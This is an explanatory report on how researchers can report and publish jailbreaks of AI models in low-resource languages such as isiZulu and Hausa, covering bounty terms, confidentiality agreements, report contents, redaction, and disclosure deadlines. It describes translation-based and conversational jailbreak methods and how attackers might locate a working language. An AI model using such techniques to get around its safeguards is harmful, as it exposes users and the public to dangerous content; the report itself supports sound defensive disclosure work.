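Anthropic's model safety bounty covers jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its models on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. Researchers apply to join and accept a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic pays more for jailbreaks that produce more detailed and accurate answers, which it scores with an internal rubric. A jailbreak in isiZulu qualifies if it gets past these filters, but one that only produces bad advice about self-harm would not, because the filters don't cover that subject. In an earlier round, Anthropic asked for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released, when any gaps in language coverage could still be fixed before release.

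The terms are much more open for cybersecurity. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic launched a programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave in AI Frontiers, anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. If a request in isiZulu gets Fable 5 to help with a cyberattack, this programme is the obvious place to report it.

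A jailbreak that yields chemical weapons information is at least as dangerous as a cyber jailbreak, yet reporting one comes with stricter terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension. The timing supports this explanation, though Anthropic may also see less danger in letting people discuss cyber findings, which defenders can use.

There may be a more general reporting channel. Piao and colleagues quote an Anthropic policy under which the company actively seeks reports on model safety concerns in Claude. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that no safe route exists outside the bounty programmes for a jailbreak involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Both could be right, because a company can welcome reports without promising a reply or a route to publication.

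### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google's vulnerability programme for AI distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three. Longpre and colleagues note that it sends content violations to other channels, including reporting tools inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of these channels. A user can give a reply a thumbs-down and label it offensive or unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot follow what happens next. A user can also report that content is illegal in their country, on a form that explicitly does not guarantee action.

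An isiZulu speaker could use either tool to flag one bad answer, but neither has a place to explain that Gemini refuses the same request in English, the detail Google's engineers would most need.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, as of August 2026, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) also excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. SpaceXAI asks people to report problems with its models to a safety email address instead.

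| Route | Who can use it | What it would take from isiZulu |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Public | A flaw with direct harm and a discrete fix, case by case |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants, with NDA | A universal jailbreak for biology |
| OpenAI content form | Any user | Answers that break its policies |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Accepted applicants, with NDA | A jailbreak of the Constitutional Classifiers |
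| Anthropic cyber programme | Anyone, no NDA | A cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| Google in-product tools | Any user | Single answers, without the method |
| Meta vulnerability programme | Public | No jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI safety address | Anyone | Any problem with a model |

An isiZulu jailbreak has a clear reporting channel only if it concerns weapons or cyberattacks. Ordinary speakers are more likely to encounter bad medical or self-harm advice, which they usually have to report through a feedback button, a content form or a general email address.

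### What happened to some actual reports

A company may not answer a report sent to the address it recommends. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to the SpaceXAI address about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's account, and he is campaigning for better channels. SpaceXAI may also have acted on the report without telling him. But he had used the company's recommended route for a finding about as serious as there could be, so someone who reports a less alarming jailbreak in isiZulu can hardly expect more attention.

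A finder with good contacts can get a developer's attention but may not get a fix. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and knows people at others. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set the timetable for fixes themselves and do not guarantee that they will act. In their experience, getting attention for a jailbreak has taken personal messages to the right staff, whom most finders do not know.

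The problem is older than chat models. Piao and colleagues cite a case in which Boucher and colleagues reported that invisible characters could disrupt several commercial language systems. Boucher's team received little response, and most providers released no fix at the time.

Reports of ordinary security bugs get a better response. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* describes how the security start-up Hacktron AI got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and, through it, the company's internal code. OpenAI thanked the researchers, paid them $6,500 and fixed the vulnerabilities, so it can clearly process outside reports when a finding fits its programme. We cannot tell from these few cases how often developers ignore jailbreak reports, and people whose reports went smoothly have less reason to write about them.

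Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because a plaintiff could later use the record to prove negligence. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it determined how a developer handled a particular report, and an overworked safety team would produce the same silence.

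### The argument over confidentiality

An NDA is meant to stop a finder from disclosing a jailbreak too soon. If details of a biology jailbreak became public before the developer had blocked it, someone could use it, and a single good answer might be enough to cause harm. The answers also stay dangerous after the fix, which is a reason to keep them confidential permanently. Anthropic has also argued that researchers may sell jailbreaks on the black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid channel for reporting them, and developers may be unwilling to run such channels without some control over the results.

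OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's bounty bars participants from disclosing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that such terms can silence a finder indefinitely, whereas traditional coordinated disclosure kept a finding private for a few months and let the finder tell other affected companies in the meantime. They consider it legally unclear whether someone who has signed can warn a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on its model. If several companies' filters miss jailbreaks in isiZulu for the same reason, an agreement with one company could protect only that company's users.

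Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. The requirement evidently puts some people off. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News complained that a participant whose submission OpenAI rejected would have no recourse. One wrote that the subject interested them but that the NDA was a lot to ask. Forum comments are weak evidence of how many good testers stay away, but so few testers combine fluent isiZulu with the right technical skills that losing even one or two could matter.

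Academic researchers have a further reason to be cautious about non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), because one that covers all findings could let the developer block publication. A team that has measured rates of unsafe responses in ten languages, for example, could be prevented from publishing its isiZulu results. Researchers should read the terms before submitting anything, and send results they plan to publish through a channel that does not require an NDA.

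Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. It would also let them inform governments and other affected developers. This seems fair for most jailbreaks, but it fits language weaknesses less well because the language's name reveals much of the method. A developer could reasonably ask a finder to withhold the name for the agreed period, but has a much weaker case for withholding it forever. Anthropic's cyber programme already operates without an NDA, though it is too new to show whether finders will keep to the agreed timing.

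### Safe harbour

To measure a language gap, a finder may have to send a model hundreds of requests that violate the developer's usage policy. In the account's logs, this testing looks much like an attack, and a monitoring rule that flags dangerous requests repeated across languages would also flag a careful tester.

A safe harbour is supposed to remove this risk. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that do not, or about one in five of the 264 companies overall. Even these may not help, because a safe harbour normally applies only within a programme's defined scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies often exclude jailbreaks from that scope, so a finder can't be sure of being protected.

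Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that a developer's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection. Someone who runs a translated test set through a script is arguably collecting data automatically. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take legal action without evidence that the researcher broke the company's published rules for testing. Testers could then know in advance what is allowed, provided the rules clearly permit harmful test requests.

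The promise of protection binds only the company that makes it. A finder who tests a bank's isiZulu assistant may have the developer's protection and still breach the bank's terms. Of the policies that mention AI, 38% also restrict who may take part or receive a reward, often by country or because of export controls. A programme could therefore turn away the native speakers best able to test a language.

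If the terms are unclear, the finder should write to the developer before a large test, name the account and outline the requests. The developer may not reply, but a dated message is some evidence of good faith if the account is later suspended.

No company can promise protection for material that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children, including synthetic ones. Testers should never try to produce it. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 reporting systems gave guidance on this. Child-safety experts they consulted recommended sending evidence only to the proper authorities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and keeping it out of any report to a developer.

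### One report for several developers

When an isiZulu jailbreak works on several companies' models, the finder currently has to report it to each company separately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the same flaw could affect them.

In 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors proposed a standard flaw report and a Disclosure Coordination Center to distribute it. The centre would send each report to the affected developers, the companies that host their models, the makers of apps built on them and government agencies. It would inform the public after a delay. It could set the length of the delay for sensitive flaws and consider requests for more time.

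FLARE-AI is a working version of part of this idea. Its creators began with the 12 existing systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. They then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who file reports wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The first questions are whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could misuse the flaw and whether child abuse material is involved. The answers determine which other questions appear. The finder can download the finished report or choose who should receive it.

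One possible recipient is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports from FLARE-AI can enter VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. Specialists review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a CVE number and publish a notice. They may decide not to act on language weaknesses, since dangerous advice in isiZulu fits the CVE definition of a vulnerability poorly. Evidence that the weakness affects several vendors would strengthen the finder's case, because CERT/CC is best at coordinating vendors.

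FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it came out on 1 July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explains that the tool delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Until that changes, a finder can use it to prepare the report but should also send the report to each developer directly.

Its creators acknowledge that they consulted mainly North American and European organisations, which may explain a gap in the form. They compared reporting systems on nearly 30 kinds of information, from the location of the problem to the affected industry, but not the language of the conversation. Some security researchers also asked for software that would recognise reports with similar meanings, so that near-identical prompts would not flood the system. Such software might treat an isiZulu report as a duplicate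 of an English one from the year before, even though the difference in language is the finding. A language field would fill the gap in the form and help the software tell the two reports apart.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house that would vet the people who submit findings, grade the findings by a common standard and notify all affected developers and government bodies at once. It would then coordinate the fix and publication, credit the finder and pay a bounty from a fund that the developers supply. CNAS would give much of this work to the US government, but this clearing house would be independent of both governments and developers.

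A clearing house could be especially useful for smaller languages. A single developer may receive one isiZulu report a year and see no reason to keep a reviewer for it. A body that received every company's reports could keep a list of speakers of many languages to call on when needed. The main objection is security, since Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not keeping reports, but a clearing house that grades jailbreaks would have to keep them at least until the developers had fixed the flaws. It would also need developers to fund it and respond to it. That is a lot to ask, because they currently answer some reports with an automated email.

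Two more modest options already exist. 0DIN accepts reports about any vendor's model and coordinates with the affected companies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to share information about jailbreaks through the forum. A finder who reports to one member can ask it to inform the others and to confirm that it has done so.

### What to put in the report

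The developer has to be able to repeat the test, whichever route the report takes. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the tester accessed it and where they were. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. Of these details, most forms have a field only for the model's name. The time of the test also matters, because a hosted model can change without notice. A session identifier lets staff find the conversation in their logs.

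Longpre and Appel also recommend naming the policy that the flaw violates and stating how often the harmful output appears. A language weakness needs some further details. Here is what an imaginary report might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and access | Exact version; programming interface; no system prompt; default settings |
| Date and place | 14 October 2026, 09:00–11:30 UTC; Durban, South Africa |
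| Language and script | isiZulu in standard spelling, without English words mixed in |
| Source of the requests | English test set, translated by a native speaker and checked by another |
| Subject | Dangerous medical advice |
| isiZulu results | 40 requests: 14 harmful answers, 20 refusals, 6 unclear |
| English results | Same 40 requests: 1 harmful answer, 39 refusals |
| Harmless requests | 40 in each language: 2 refused in isiZulu, 1 in English |
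| Form of conversation | Single requests, each in a new chat |
| Who judged the answers | Two native speakers, working separately; they disagreed on 3 |
| Disclosure | Not public; sent to two other developers; the finder hopes to publish |

In this example, the unsafe rate is 35% in isiZulu and 2.5% in English, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. With only 40 requests per language, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 17 to 48 points. This interval is too wide to rank isiZulu against other languages, but it leaves little doubt that the gap exists on these requests, which is what the developer needs to know first.

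Models can answer the same request differently each time, so the finder should repeat a few of the important ones. OpenAI's safety programme, for instance, requires attacks that hijack an AI agent to work at least half the time. Ten attempts can easily give the wrong impression, because an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% will succeed fewer than five times in 38% of such tests. The finder still needs a variety of requests, since sending 40 requests five times each produces 200 answers but tests only 40 requests. If the finder stopped early because an answer looked like usable weapons information, the report should say so to explain the small sample.

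The report should include the original isiZulu text, a translation by someone who knows both languages, and a short note on any phrase that does not translate well. If it includes only a machine translation, the recipient could object that the harmful meaning came from the translation tool rather than the model. The isiZulu speakers should also explain why an answer is unclear, because "grammatical, but recommends a plant that does not exist" is much more useful to an engineer than "unclear".

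Very few forms include a question about whether the finding is already public or soon will be, although the people who sort reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities. The finder should volunteer it. The finder can leave the model's most dangerous answers out of the first message, especially if it goes to a general email address. A summary and the counts are enough for that message, which can include an offer to send the rest by a secure method.

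### Whether the person reading it knows the language

A careful report may be wasted if nobody who receives it reads isiZulu. OpenAI states that its Safety and Security Bug Bounty teams sort the reports it receives, but does not mention which languages they cover. At some companies, an outside bounty platform sorts the reports first. Outsiders also have difficulty knowing which team to ask, since Piao and colleagues leave to future research the question of which department receives AI reports sent through separate channels.

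A reviewer who does not know the language will probably rely on a translation tool or a judging model, and errors by either can make the finding look weaker than it is. If the developer pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are, as Anthropic's bounty does, a poor translation could also reduce the reward.

The finder can ask in the first message who will assess the isiZulu text and offer to put the reviewer in touch with one of the native speakers. If the developer rejects the report, saying the answers were harmless or incoherent, the finder can fairly ask whether an isiZulu speaker read them. Developers could remove this doubt by listing the languages their reviewers read and hiring a translator for the rest. Translating a few pages of isiZulu would cost very little compared with a $50,000 bounty.

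## How much technical detail to publish

A developer that receives a private report needs nearly everything the researcher has, but the public needs much less, so the researcher must decide separately what to include in a paper or blog post. Suppose a researcher finds that a hosted chat model gives harmful answers to 4% of 200 test requests in English and to 30% of the same requests in Hausa. The researcher could publish anything from a one-sentence warning to a program that repeats the whole test.

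### From a bare warning to working code

The researcher can publish the least detail by saying only that the model is less safe in some languages than in English. This gives companies that build on the model a reason to test the languages their customers use. Attackers learn almost nothing, because the general weakness has been public since 2023. But other researchers cannot check such a vague warning, and the developer can easily dismiss it.

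Overall rates show how large the problem is. If the researcher reports 4% in English and an average of 12% across five other languages, deployers can compare this model with others, but so can attackers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives results at about this level of detail. It comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds tests for AI systems, and measures how well eight open-weight models withstand known jailbreak techniques. It gives each model an overall grade but reports results for each subject, such as weapons or hate, only as averages over all eight models.

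A rate also depends on the judge. MLCommons reports in its FAQ for version 0.5 of the benchmark that the automated judge had a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. If that is the share of safe answers the judge marked as unsafe, a model that never gave a harmful answer would have had almost a third of its answers marked unsafe. Publishing the judge's error rate helps readers without helping attackers.

Once the researcher names Hausa, organisations that serve Hausa speakers know what to test, and other researchers can try to confirm the result with their own requests, but attackers also know which language to try.

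A general description of the technique, such as whether the model failed on single requests or only in long conversations, shows engineers at other companies where to look. It also saves an attacker some searching, but the attacker still has to work out the wording. MLCommons lists cross-language attacks among the types it tested in version 0.5 but does not disclose the specific attack strings.

Some test prompts would help an attacker more than others. The Brown researchers used a public tool to translate requests from AdvBench, which was already public, so withholding the translations would have protected very little. A conversation steered by a fluent speaker reveals more, because much of its success depends on the wording. In the isiZulu conversations run by Marx and Dunaiski, success varied widely between testers, and a full transcript from the best one could pass on some of that person's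 skill to readers.

The model's answers are the most dangerous material to publish if they contain usable instructions, because a reader would no longer need the jailbreak. Other researchers can use the answers, mainly to check the scoring, but a description is often enough. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* notes that the harmful answers obtained through translation were less detailed than those from a well-known English jailbreak text, which tells readers something about severity without giving them the answers.

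Redaction is another option. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) studied how commercial models act on hidden or indirect instructions. When a model produced something close to malicious code, he replaced system calls, file paths and similar details with placeholders but kept the order of the steps. Readers can see that the model produced a plan, though a skilled programmer could probably fill in some of the gaps. Redacting a chemical recipe this way would be much riskier, because the order of the steps may be the part an attacker lacks.

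Code can mean a script that counts answers and calculates confidence intervals, which is safe to release and helps catch mistakes, or a tool that writes and sends attacks automatically. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) withheld the attack prompts used in *ADVERSA* but released a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write such prompts. The practical risk may be modest, since the model succeeded in only 4 of 15 conversations and ran on four expensive processors, but anyone who can run it needs the missing prompts less. Withholding code also protects less than it seems, because AI agents can rebuild attacks from published papers. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used them this way in *Jailbreak Foundry* and produced working attacks, including from some papers that had no official code.

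Publishing more detail does not always increase the danger. A script for calculating confidence intervals is harmless, while naming the language in which a jailbreak works, such as Hausa, may help an attacker more than publishing 200 translated requests.

### What seven teams chose

The table compares four studies of language weaknesses with three broader studies of jailbreaks. A dash means the point is unconfirmed.

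| Study | Told developers first | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* | OpenAI | Languages, rates for each, full technique, examples of answers | Nothing announced |
| Deng and colleagues | – | Languages, rates, test requests | – |
| Marx and Dunaiski | No disclosure statement | Languages, models, rates, general technique | No link to translated requests, conversations or code |
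| Ifebi and colleagues | None mentioned in the main text | Languages, rates for each type of alteration, benchmark, code | Nothing announced |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Nobody, because the techniques were known | Code, attacker model, logs, scores | Attack prompts; two of the five test objectives |
| Schwarz | Affected providers | Method, sanitised prompts, scoring rules, summary results | Full transcripts, high-risk details |
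| Maple and colleagues | Notice under MLCommons policy | Overall grades by model, pooled results by subject and attack category, judge's error rates | Specific attacks, prompts, code, results by model for each subject |

Among the language studies, only the Brown paper is confirmed to have been preceded by a private warning to a developer. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing, then disclosed everything. They argued that anyone with a translation tool could carry out the attack, so malicious users would eventually discover it. They also wanted developers and researchers to pay more attention to low-resource languages. Both reasons are persuasive for plain translation in 2023, but the first is much weaker for an attack that depends on a fluent speaker's skill.

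Marx and Dunaiski may have told developers without saying so in their preprint, which covers models from five companies. An engineer at any of those companies would want to know whether a colleague had already received the conversations. A disclosure statement needs only a few sentences on whom the team told and when, what it withheld, and how to request it.

*ADVERSA* states clearly that Owiredu-Ashley told no vendor, but the reason it gives is less convincing. It says the successful prompts used familiar ways of framing a request, such as academic work. However, three of the four successes came on the first message to a leading model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI knew the technique but may not have known that it still worked on those requests, so a short email to each would have been worthwhile.

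The description of the released files also leaves it unclear whether the harmful answers are public. Owiredu-Ashley lists conversation logs among the files but writes elsewhere that the generated content was not distributed. A list of the files with a one-line description of each would avoid the problem.

Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that *Minionese* makes vulnerable combinations of language and attack accessible. They say they reduce the risk by emphasising why the models fail rather than optimised attacks or harmful answers. This is a weak safeguard for a public benchmark of 55,440 prompts, even though half of them are harmless, because the paper also shows which alteration works best in each language. However, the three models are open-weight, so anyone can already remove their refusals by retraining. The greater risk is that someone will run the same prompts against a commercial model,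 though its developer can also run them and has good reason to do so first.

### When the language is the whole method

An attacker who already has a public English request and a translation tool needs only the name of a language in which the model will answer it. Publishing that name gives away most of the attack, but if a report withholds it, speakers of the language won't know that the warning applies to them.

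Naming a language that bypasses a model's safeguards helps an attacker less when many other languages also work. According to *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Google's translation service covered 77 low-resource languages in 2023 and charged $0.02 per 1,000 characters, so translating a 100-character request into all of them would have cost about 15 cents. If only one of the 77 works, an attacker who tries them in random order needs 39 attempts on average, and knowing the name saves 38. If 20 of them work, the average is under four attempts (78 ÷ 21), and knowing the name of one saves fewer than three.

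Secrecy therefore protects most when the weakness is rare, as it may now be for plain translation on the leading commercial models. Secrecy also makes the attacker easier to notice on a hosted model whose developer monitors the languages involved, because 39 attempts at the same weapons request stand out more than one in Hausa.

Speakers have no comparable way to find out which languages are affected. A Hausa speaker with a medical question will not first test the model with 200 harmful requests. If the researcher publishes only that "one African language" is affected, a clinic using isiZulu may drop a tool that works well, and a clinic using Hausa may keep using a dangerous one.

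The compromise of naming only a group of languages can easily fail both to hinder attackers and to inform speakers. Suppose the weak language is isiZulu and the researcher writes "a Nguni language", which leaves roughly four candidates. An attacker would need 2.5 attempts on average to find the right one, and speakers of all four would be unsure whether the warning applied to them.

The benefit of withholding a language's name also depends on what is already public. The Brown paper named isiZulu, Scottish Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in 2023, so an attacker would probably start with those. Leaving isiZulu out of a new paper therefore protects very little, though leaving out a language that nobody has written about protects somewhat more. If the jailbreak requires a fluent speaker to hold a long conversation with the model, the language's name is only a small part of the method, and the researcher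 can publish the name and withhold the transcripts.

Whether to name the language also depends on the subject. If a model gives bad self-harm advice in Swahili, the researcher should name Swahili, because doing so greatly helps speakers and the organisations that serve them and gives an attacker almost nothing. If plain Hausa requests yield usable weapons information, there is a good case for withholding the language's name until the developer has blocked those requests. Deployers can be warned privately in the meantime.

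Many models will have both problems in the same language. Publishing the medical result for Hausa would help an attacker find the weapons result, because the attacker would try other subjects. A researcher could ask the developer to block the weapons requests first, and could publish the rest once that is done, without waiting for a complete fix.

Pooling results, as MLCommons does, is another way to hide the most sensitive one. The researcher could publish each language's average over all subjects and each subject's average over all languages, without showing the rate for weapons in Hausa. But readers can sometimes work out that rate from the averages. For example, a test might cover four languages and four subjects, with equal numbers of requests. If the unsafe rate were 81% for weapons in Hausa and 1% everywhere else, the published averages would be 21% for Hausa, 21% for weapons and 1%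 for every other language and subject.

A language that averages 1% over four subjects cannot have a rate above 4% in any of them. The weapons rates for the four languages add up to 84 percentage points, and the three languages other than Hausa account for at most 12. The Hausa rate must therefore be at least 72%, so pooling has hidden almost nothing. Pooling works when failures are spread over many languages and subjects. When they are concentrated, the researcher has to leave out either the averages by language or the averages by subject.

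### The case for letting others repeat the test

Because Deng and colleagues published the MultiJail test requests, Lee and colleagues could run them on newer models, and they found that most of the leading ones no longer had a large gap. If the requests had stayed private, people might still be applying the 2023 figures to models that behave very differently.

Other researchers can also find mistakes, including ones that a developer would need to resolve before acting. In the abstract of their preprint, Marx and Dunaiski attribute the highest machine-translated Afrikaans rate, 78.2%, to GPT-4o-mini and the highest Kiswahili rate, 70.9%, to DeepSeek, but in the conclusion they swap the two models. A spreadsheet listing the model, language and result for each conversation would show which version is correct without revealing the conversations themselves.

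Even a spreadsheet like this lets an attacker look up exactly which requests succeeded if each row carries the number of a request in a public test set. To prevent this, the researcher can list the requests used in one file and put the results in another, with the numbers scrambled. Others can then rerun the same set and check the totals.

Withholding prompts can leave important results unexplained. Maple and colleagues found that three of the larger models gave fewer harmful answers when attacked than when given the plain requests. The models may be unusually robust, may have misunderstood the altered requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak. The automated judge may also have made mistakes. Outsiders could investigate these explanations much more easily if they had the prompts and answers.

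The best objection to publishing test requests is that developers may train on them, which would inflate later scores. Maple and colleagues cite both this and the risk of misuse as reasons to withhold their attacks. They would tell developers in general terms how a model fails but protect the test items.

That makes sense for a benchmark that MLCommons plans to reuse, but a developer needs more than a general report that its model fails in Hausa. The researcher with 200 requests could give the developer 100 and keep the other 100 to check the fix. If the unsafe rate fell from 30% to 2% on the first half but only to 20% on the second, the developer would have fixed mainly the examples it had seen. Publishing the first half later would still let others repeat part of the study.

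### The case for holding details back

Researchers cannot withdraw a jailbreak once they publish it. Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. They considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether the content has a lawful use. They also asked how sophisticated the likely attackers are and whether those attackers lack information or physical materials. Describing how to build a weapon adds less danger when the main obstacle is scarce materials than when it is a lack of knowledge.

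These criteria led to different plans for two of the most serious subjects, because the decision depended on who could use the figures as well as on severity. For weapons capable of mass harm, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average over all the models they test. For child sexual exploitation, they expect to publish results for each model in future versions, because child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to abuse.

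They also adopted a member organisation's condition that results for a particular model and subject should appear only with margins of error. The benchmark cannot yet meet this condition, partly because it has only 24 original requests per subject. The same condition would suit language studies. If a model gives harmful answers to 6 of 24 requests in Hausa, the rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 45%. Publishing only the 25% figure could alarm speakers or unfairly damage a developer, and the true rate might still be higher.

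Another argument for restraint is that some attackers have little technical skill and would benefit from ready-made wording. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports in AI Frontiers that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attack planning. The group operates in a region where Hausa is widely spoken, so researchers should not assume every attacker starts in English and needs a translation tool.

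The usual argument for publishing details is that determined attackers will find a jailbreak without the paper. They may see it elsewhere, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X. That argument is a good reason not to hide a well-known technique, but it doesn't justify printing the most effective version, which a less capable attacker might never have found alone.

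The narrower NDA that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would let researchers publish a general description. For most language weaknesses, researchers could safely add counts, scoring rules and plain test requests. Hiding the translation of a request that anyone can read in English achieves little. Researchers should keep successful long conversations and answers about weapons private, but they can let a few people inspect them.

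### Restricted files and cryptographic commitments

Schwarz publishes his method, sanitised prompts and scoring rules, and shares full transcripts in confidence with peer reviewers and affected providers. Owiredu-Ashley offers the withheld material on request but reserves some of it for verified AI safety researchers. Maple and colleagues keep complete records for authorised auditors and researchers, and so far a member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations.

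These arrangements are better than no access, but the team that made the claim usually decides who may check it. A Hausa linguist at a Nigerian university may be the best person to judge the answers but not qualify as a peer reviewer, a provider or a verified AI safety researcher. A research team could publish its access conditions in advance, make language experts eligible, and ask a university or other third party to hold the files in case its members move on.

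Anyone who later receives restricted files also needs to know that nobody has altered them. Schwarz offers reviewers and affected providers a cryptographic commitment for this purpose. Commitments usually use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters (64 for SHA-256, a common choice). Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string.

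The Hausa researcher would put the transcripts into one archive, calculate its hash and print the 64-character result in the paper. A year later, an auditor who receives the archive can recalculate the hash. If it matches the one in the paper, the auditor has the same files that the researcher had at publication. If the researcher has since changed one "refused" to "harmful", the hashes will differ. Readers without the archive learn nothing useful from the hash.

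A single hash covers the whole archive, so an auditor needs every file to check it. If the researcher instead publishes a separate hash for each transcript, an auditor can verify the medical conversations without seeing the ones about weapons.

A matching hash does not show that the transcripts are genuine, since a dishonest researcher could have invented them before calculating it. The developer can check by looking up the session identifiers in its own logs. The hash also does not show that the archive is complete, because the researcher may have left out conversations that did not fit the conclusion. Publishing the number of requests in the test plan beforehand would make such omissions harder.

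A researcher could also commit to the name of the language, to prove later that the finding concerned Hausa, for example. Hashing the word "Hausa" by itself would not hide it, because an attacker could hash the names of all the world's roughly 7,000 languages in less than a second and look for the match. The researcher should add a long random string to the name before hashing it and keep that string secret until the name is public. An attacker would then have to guess the string as well, which is not feasible if it is long enough.

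## When to publish

A researcher who has decided how much to say about a weakness in Hausa still has to choose a date. Most disclosure policies follow one of four rules:

- **Publish at once.** The developer learns of the weakness at the same time as everyone else. This is full disclosure.
- **Publish after a fixed deadline.** The researcher tells the developer privately, names a date and publishes on that date even if the weakness remains.
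- **Publish once fixed.** The researcher sets no date and waits for the developer to finish.
- **Never publish without consent.** The developer can keep the finding private even after fixing it.

The researcher controls the date under an immediate release or a deadline, and the developer controls it under the other two rules.

OpenAI nearly follows the consent rule when it finds bugs in other companies' software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) states that publication usually requires the vendor's explicit consent and sets no strict timeline. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) justifies this by saying that the company expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix. But OpenAI may still publish if a vendor is unresponsive or careless, if attackers are already using the bug, or if the public interest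 requires it. The confidentiality terms in its own bounties appear to give outside researchers much less freedom to publish.

### Where the 90-day deadline comes from

The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software. Google's researchers had let vendors choose when to disclose a flaw for more than a decade. Google Project Zero (2019) recalls that many fixes took over six months and some never came. These delays mattered more because the team had growing evidence that attackers were finding many of the same flaws. It wanted a deadline that would make vendors fix them faster.

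Google (2015) called its 90-day deadline a "middle-of-the-road" choice. At the time, CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers, 120. Nobody based the 90-day figure on a study of how long repairs should take. Google also added a 14-day grace period for vendors that commit to releasing a fix just after the deadline. If attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets only seven days.

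Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities that Project Zero reported between February 2015 and July 2025 and that have since been resolved or published, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) in the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements in the industry may explain part of the change. Project Zero understands that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so some of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for other researchers' reports. This prioritization gives someone reporting a weakness in isiZulu a reason to set a deadline too.

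Project Zero's policy has changed several times. Until 2019, the team usually published when the vendor released a fix or on day 90, whichever came first. Willis (2020) announced a trial in which the team would wait the full 90 days even if a fix came sooner. Vendors had too often been "papering over the cracks", leaving attackers able to revive an exploit with small changes, and the team hoped guaranteed time would encourage more thorough repairs. It also hoped vendors would finish early to give users longer to install the patch.

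Willis (2021) reported a year later that vendors had not sped up much. Project Zero therefore adopted its "90+30" policy, which gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix and users another 30 days to install it before Project Zero publishes the details. If a vendor releases a fix on day 47, Project Zero publishes on day 77. If there is no fix by day 90, it publishes that day. Willis expected to shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022, and then further, but Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* still gives 90 and 30.

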